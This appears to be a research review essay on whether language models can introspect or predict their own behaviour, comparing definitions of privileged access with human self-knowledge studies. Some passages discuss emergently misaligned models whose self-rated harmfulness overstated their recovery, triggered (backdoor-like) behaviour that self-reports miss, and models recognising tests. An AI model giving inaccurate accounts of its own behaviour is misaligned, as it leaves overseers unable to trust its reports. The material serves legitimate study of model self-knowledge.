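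The added numbers are the same for every question. A general push toward risk could make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked about its preference, even if its answer doesn't depend on examining its choices. The numbers for risky gambles had almost no effect for insecure code, so the push seems to be specific to each trait. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), summarizing related work, reports that such self-reports get worse when the trained behavior appears only after a trigger. One would expect this if they come from a constant push.

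Self-descriptions can also change more than behavior does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in many other ways. They then fine-tuned the models on the right answers. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three models.

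| Stage of the trivia models | Measured harmfulness | Harmfulness the models attribute to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After training on right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with their measured harmfulness, and the two scores were strongly correlated (0.79) across all 15 models in the study. But the second round of training removed about three quarters of the self-rated harmfulness and only about two fifths of the measured harmfulness, with most of the mismatch coming from the two smaller models. The measured score came from the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so a usually harmless model could still score high, while its self-rating might describe its typical behavior. Even so, someone who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how much the smaller models had recovered.

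The stored-description objection applies to Plunkett and colleagues' main result, because decision weights are stable facts that a model could store. One constant push could not encode 500 random weights, but fine-tuning the whole model could. The objection applies less directly to the new characters. The researchers never trained the models on those characters' choices, so any stored description of them would have to come from the models' original training.

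In the experiments by Binder and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, a model could not rely on a general description of itself, such as "I often follow hints". Such a description would not let it predict which letter it would choose on a particular nonsense question it had never seen, or that the second character of its next reply is now "h". To get these right, the model has to compute something about the specific question.

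### Whether the model merely repeats a trained answer

Naphade and colleagues describe a simpler way for a model to answer questions about itself. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use a word from a list of 50 random labels as the first or second word of its answer. They never trained it to answer questions about itself, but after fine-tuning it gave the trained labels more often than before when asked questions such as "What will my first word likely be?"

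The paper concludes that a model can learn to introspect from ordinary training, because it comes to associate the answer to a prompt with the answer to questions about that prompt. The result also supports another explanation, that the model may have learned to produce a certain label whenever a certain question appears in the text, whatever the user asked. Restricting the model's output to the 50 labels made this more likely. A useful control would be to ask Qwen what another model's first word would be. If Qwen gave the same label, the training would have attached the label to the question, and its answer would not be about itself.

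This objection is strongest for the nonsense questions that Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer. To explain its behavior on one of those, the model had to name the answer it would give without the hint, which was the trained answer. A learned association could produce much of the 90.5 percent accuracy on these questions. It explains less of the 79.8 percent accuracy on new nonsense questions, for which the model had no trained answer to repeat.

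Binder and colleagues' result is harder to explain by a learned association, because the retraining used different prompts from the test, and the test asked for a property of the reply, such as its second character. A learned association could supply the new reply, but the model would still need something like self-simulation to work out the character.

The objection does not apply to the decision weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state choices, and the models later reported numbers that had never appeared in that training, so they had no trained answer to repeat.

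*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. This objection applies to the models of Binder and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, which were trained on thousands of examples of self-prediction or self-explanation before the test. It does not apply to the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 in the decision-weight experiment, because those models had not yet been trained to report. But those results are the most vulnerable to the stored-description objection, so none of the three studies avoids both problems.

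### Changing the model without training it

Changing the model's behavior during a single answer would avoid both objections, because the model couldn't store anything new. Guo and colleagues came close to this with activation patching. They gave the model two exam questions with the same hint, which changed its answer to one question but not the other. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one question into the other, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer and how far it shifted the model's prediction about whether the hint mattered.

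Across the swap locations, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the trained model, 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty, and 0.20 for the original Qwen. This suggests that training made the model's explanations depend on the same internal states that determine its answers.

The results were less clear when Guo and colleagues compared the explanations with the model's answer without the hint. The two changed together when the researchers copied states from a question where the hint mattered into one where it did not, but not when they copied states the other way. They have no explanation for the difference.

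Copying states between questions is a flawed test of self-knowledge because it partly replaces one question with another, and a good outside predictor would also change its prediction if it read a different question. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and change only the model's tendency, for example by adding a fixed vector to its internal states that makes it follow hints more often. If the model's predictions then shifted to match its new behavior on each question, neither a stored description nor a trained answer could explain the shift. An outside predictor trained on the model's earlier behavior could not tell that the model had changed.

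## What a self-prediction advantage would show about privileged access

After training, GPT-4o and Llama can each predict details of their own next reply better than the other model can. Researchers who accept these results still disagree about what the results show, because they define introspection and privileged access differently. The definitions differ mainly on what an outside observer may do to match the model's self-predictions, and on whether the model has to represent its own state or only use it.

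### Rival definitions

Binder and colleagues require the model to report a fact about itself that a stronger model trained on the same data fails to report. They leave open how the model arrived at that fact.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) sets a weaker standard, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. Comşa and Shanahan call this conception lightweight because it does not require the direct, immediate awareness that many philosophers consider essential. A model could arrive at the description by rationalizing its recent conduct or by simulating what it would do next, and the description need not be more accurate than an observer's.

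Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the reading when they wake up, and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and their body temperature caused the answer, but anyone else who saw the thermometer would have known as much. They therefore require the model's report to be more reliable than anything a third party could manage with the same computation or less:

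reliability(self-report) > reliability(p), for every third-party process p with cost(p) ≤ cost(self-report)

This is a demanding standard for self-prediction. The target predicts the second character of its reply by reading the prompt and a question about it, then answering in one forward pass. With roughly the same computation, a third party could run the target on the prompt and look at the second character. At temperature zero this would nearly always be right, whereas GPT-4o's predictions about itself were right 49.4 percent of the time on average. If the third party may run the target, predicting a short reply can never count as introspection. The paper lets the third party prompt the model in its temperature example, which is hard to reconcile with its citing Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of self-access.

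Belinda Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, defines a model as having privileged access if it describes itself more faithfully than a second model that has the same resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. She points out that this definition excludes a model that only simulates itself and observes the result, because the second model could run the same simulation.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer much less information, only the texts that go into and come out of the model. Under its definition, a model has strict privileged access to anything it can read from its internal states that this observer cannot reliably work out. In a test built to this standard, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that a classifier computed from the model's internal states. Because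 the words never changed, a reader of the conversation could not tell what the score measured. Across four models and three datasets, the models sometimes moved the score in the right direction, but only slightly and not consistently. The test measures control over internal states, so it bears on self-prediction only indirectly.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets no outside rival. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

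1. Accuracy. The description is true.
2. Grounding. The description would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so fails this criterion.
3. Internality. The state affects the description inside the model, and the model does not infer it from text that it has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation. The model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it. Suppose researchers push a model's internal activity toward the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because of the push, without having recognized anything about itself.

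Binder and colleagues' trained models do fairly well on the first three. They predicted short replies more accurately than outsiders did, they wrote nothing before predicting, and GPT-4o's predictions changed with its behavior after retraining. Nobody has shown that they meet the fourth, and Lindsey concedes that his experiments offer only indirect evidence of such representations.

The table shows how each definition treats a model that predicts its answer by computing it internally.

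| Definition | What the model's report has to achieve | Does internal self-simulation count? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Beat a stronger model that has the target's training data | Yes |
| Comşa and Shanahan | Be accurate, with the internal state as a cause | Yes |
| Aoki and colleagues | Beat an observer who has only the target's input and output texts | Yes, if the observer cannot infer the answer |
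| *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* | Beat any third-party process of equal or lower cost | No, if the third party may run the target |
| Li | Beat a second model with equal resources and access to the target's inputs and outputs | No |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Use information that the input does not contain, and rest on a representation of the model's own state | It meets only the first condition |
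| Lindsey | Meet the four criteria | No, he calls it self-modeling |

### The temperature study

Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. Gemini appeared to judge correctly, but Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald suspected that it was only judging how creative the sentence was.

In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 responses per model. Whatever its actual temperature, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Three of the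 four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about a fictional creature.

A second experiment used only the sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 or below) or high temperatures (1.5 or above). It compared a model's judgment of the sentence it had just written (self-reflection) with predictions by the same model in a new conversation and by a different model.

Half of the temperatures were low and half were high, so guessing would be right about half the time, and no condition did better than guessing. Self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by another model, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models' sentences.

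Only the comparison between a different model and the same model in a new conversation resembles self-prediction experiments, in which the target predicts its answer before giving it.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Temperature takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities, when a separate step picks the next token, so the network never receives the setting and can detect it only from the words picked. A model could in principle notice that it had written words it considers improbable, but one short sentence provides little evidence. The design also seems to have put self-reflection at a disadvantage. The models wrote the sentence and the judgment in a single response, so the judgment of a sentence written at temperature 2 was also sampled at temperature 2, while the other two conditions used temperature 0. No condition can show an advantage when all of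 them are at chance. The network does compute the model's answer to a question, so failure on temperature is little evidence about whether the model can predict that answer.

### Whether running one's own weights is access

The argument for counting a self-prediction advantage as evidence of privileged access is that the target model already has the weights that produce its answers, while an outsider has to estimate those answers from examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* is skeptical of most claims about machine introspection but accepts this one, because an external observer cannot recover the simulated reply from the prompt.

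On one philosophical account of self-knowledge, people find out what they believe by thinking about the world. When asked whether they believe it will rain, for example, they consider the weather rather than search their mind for a belief about it. If this is right, a model that predicts its answer to a question by working out the answer is doing something similar.

The argument against this view is that using internal states cannot be enough for introspection, because every computation in a language model uses them. A model that labels a film review as negative gets that judgment from its internal states, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* compares introspection to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The paper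 requires introspection to involve second-order computation of this kind, in which one state of the model represents something about another.

A model can simulate itself without representing itself. To give the second character of "Fuji", it has to arrive at the word and know how to spell it, but it does not have to represent itself as something that would say "Fuji". Blandfort and Pawar's results on exam questions also suggest this, since the models apparently worked on the questions even when predicting another model's accuracy.

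Someone who only wants to know what a model would answer does not need to know whether it represented itself when making the prediction, but that person could also run the model. Running the model cannot settle some questions, such as whether it behaved well because it recognized a test. Those questions call for a report about the model's state or the cause of its behavior, and the model's skill at predicting its next answer gives little reason to trust such a report.

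### Self-modeling without awareness

Lindsey takes a position between the two. He attributes the self-prediction advantage to a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but adds that neither Binder and colleagues' results nor Song and colleagues' show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing. He would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states and call the rest self-modeling, self-knowledge or self-simulation.

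Suppose a model has to predict whether it would raise prices on loyal customers. It applies its own concept of fair treatment, which it formed in training and which would be slightly different in another model. Its prediction tends to match its choice because both come from the same concept, and it doesn't have to examine that concept to make the prediction.

This fits the near-ties between a model and its close relatives, but for the same reason it is hard to distinguish experimentally from the resemblance view. Lindsey's reading would be in doubt only if a target predicted its own behavior clearly better than a sibling that behaved exactly as it did.

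Whether models have awareness in the stronger sense is a separate dispute, with separate experiments. Lindsey added patterns of activity that represent a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal states of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials under the best settings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports a version of the experiment on open models with an extra condition, which left the internal states unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in those trials too. When they could answer that the prompt was the cause, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

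*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong even when they cannot reliably say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting a disturbance without identifying it would not let a model predict its answer to a particular question, so even clear evidence of this ability would do little to explain a self-prediction advantage.

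### Knowing what and knowing why

A model can correctly predict its answer to an arithmetic problem by solving the problem. Its account of how it reached the answer may still be wrong, and Lindsey notes that models sometimes misdescribe the mechanism they use for calculations.

In principle, good enough self-prediction would also reveal causes. A model that could predict its answer to every edited version of a prompt could compare the predictions and see which edits mattered. But errors accumulate quickly. Suppose a model predicts its answer to any one edited prompt with 80 percent accuracy, its errors are independent, and it wants to know which of ten facts in a patient's record influence its verdict. It has to predict its verdict with each fact changed in turn. The chance that all ten predictions are right is:

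0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A model that predicts single answers well would get the full list of causes right about one time in nine. The list is even harder to get right when some facts matter only in combination, since ten facts form 45 pairs.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this ability in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Seven models classified short records, for example by predicting whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. Each model then had to change the record so that its own classification would flip. The records had only two to four features, so the researchers could run a model on every possible combination of values and find the smallest change that would have flipped its classification.

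When the researchers did not ask for a small change, the models nearly always flipped their verdicts but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 named the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time when asked for a house it would value above $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of changes that flipped the verdict fell from 97 to 36 percent. Averaged over all models and datasets, the models found a smallest sufficient change 14.9 percent of the time.

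The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no attempt to predict its own verdict. The model referred to the classifier as though it were another model. When they told it to predict its verdict on each candidate before settling on one, the share of changes that worked rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. The study had no outside predictor, so it shows how poorly these models identified their own thresholds, but not whether another model would have identified them any better.

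Karvonen and colleagues included an outside predictor and found no self-prediction advantage. Binder and colleagues also found none when they tested predictions of whether an inserted opinion or an "Are you sure?" would change an answer. An advantage at predicting the next reply therefore does not show that the model's explanations are accurate, and those need to be tested separately.

### What people know about themselves

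Psychologists have run similar comparisons on people since the 1970s. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows (1977) asked participants to read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counselor. The researchers varied several details, such as whether she was attractive, had good grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated her and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

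The design resembles a modern test with counterfactual inputs. The researchers measured each detail's effect by comparing groups, and they used observers as outside predictors. The participants' reports closely matched the observers' guesses but, except for ratings of intelligence, did not match the measured effects well.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their behavior with the same common theories about causes that an observer would use. In one of their own studies, 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part. In another study, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but said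 they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that they expected people to misjudge. They admit that their own judgments were no better, since most of the influences they expected to work had no effect. Outsiders and insiders tied in this research because both were about equally wrong, not because both predicted well.

Other psychologists objected that several of the studies behind this conclusion used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. The study also had each participant read only one version of the file, so it measured average effects. A person who was unusually put off by the spilled coffee could report that correctly and still be counted as wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem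 with language models by running the same model on both versions.

Later work looked for the conditions under which people report accurately. MacCoun (1983), in *In Search of Introspection*, drew on theories suggesting that people can do so when they process information "mindfully". Beauvois and Cambon (1997) revisited Nisbett and Bellows's experiment and found that reports did not match the real effects when participants were forming an impression of someone, but did when participants were memorizing the information. They suggest that the memorizing group had based its judgments on causal theories, so reports drawn from the same theories would be accurate. If so, a report can be accurate without coming from introspection.

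People do better on choices that involve weighing a few stated attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 between the weights people said they gave each attribute and the weights that best fitted their choices. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had expected participants to know much less.

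Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, studied whether people can predict what they will do. Before a charity flower sale at a university, 83 percent of students said they would buy a flower, and they expected 56 percent of their peers to do so. Only 43 percent did, so the students' predictions about other people were much closer than their predictions about themselves. ScienceBlog (2001) describes another of the experiments, in which students had to divide an easy and a hard task between themselves and someone else. Many predicted that they would take the hard one, particularly if the other person was a 10-year-old girl. Most of those who faced the real choice took the easy one, and the girl's age made no difference.

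One reason is that people allow for circumstances when predicting others' behavior but ignore them when predicting their own. According to The Psychologist, Balcetis and Dunning tested this with situations such as helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle alone or in a group. The error is not universal, since Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008) found in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* that people from collectivist cultures predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist cultures did.

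Blandfort and Pawar's models showed a similar bias in their own favor, but such a bias does not rule out self-knowledge. A person may overestimate how often they give to charity and still know better than a stranger which appeals would persuade them to give. Epley and Dunning's experiments compare average predictions with average behavior, so they cannot detect this kind of knowledge. The self-prediction advantage can detect it because it scores each prediction against the target's actual answer.

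### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations of a self-prediction advantage remain: the target may be a more capable predictor, it may have knowledge and tendencies that an outsider doesn't share, or it may have access to its internal states. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation is the only one at work and all simulators have the same evidence.

The last column uses "access" in the strict sense, meaning information that even a model with identical behavior would lack. If running one's own weights also counted as access, the column's predictions would be the same as those for shared priors, because a sibling that computes the same answers would predict the target equally well. In the test of changed behavior, the sibling has to undergo the same retraining as the target. Otherwise it will predict the target less well than the target predicts itself, whichever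 explanation is correct.

| Test | General capability | Shared priors | Access to internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way cross-prediction | The stronger model predicts both targets better | Each model predicts itself better, and the gap shrinks as the models become more alike | Each model predicts itself better, and some gap remains however alike they are |
| Near-identical sibling as the outsider | Tie | Tie, apart from questions on which the two behave differently | The target wins even on questions where the two behave the same |
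| Changed behavior | Predictions follow the old behavior until the simulator sees examples of the new one | The target's predictions follow the new behavior if it answers the question itself, and a retrained sibling's do so equally well | The target's predictions follow the new behavior more closely than a retrained sibling's do |
| Swapped explanations | The stronger model's explanations help readers more, whichever model they describe | The target's explanations help more than an unrelated model's and about as much as a sibling's | The target's explanations help more than a sibling's, even if the sibling has seen the target's past answers |
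| Why-questions | The stronger model identifies causes better, whichever model it is judging | The target beats models that react differently to edits and ties with a sibling | The target beats every equally trained outsider, including a sibling, above all on causes that the conversation does not reveal |
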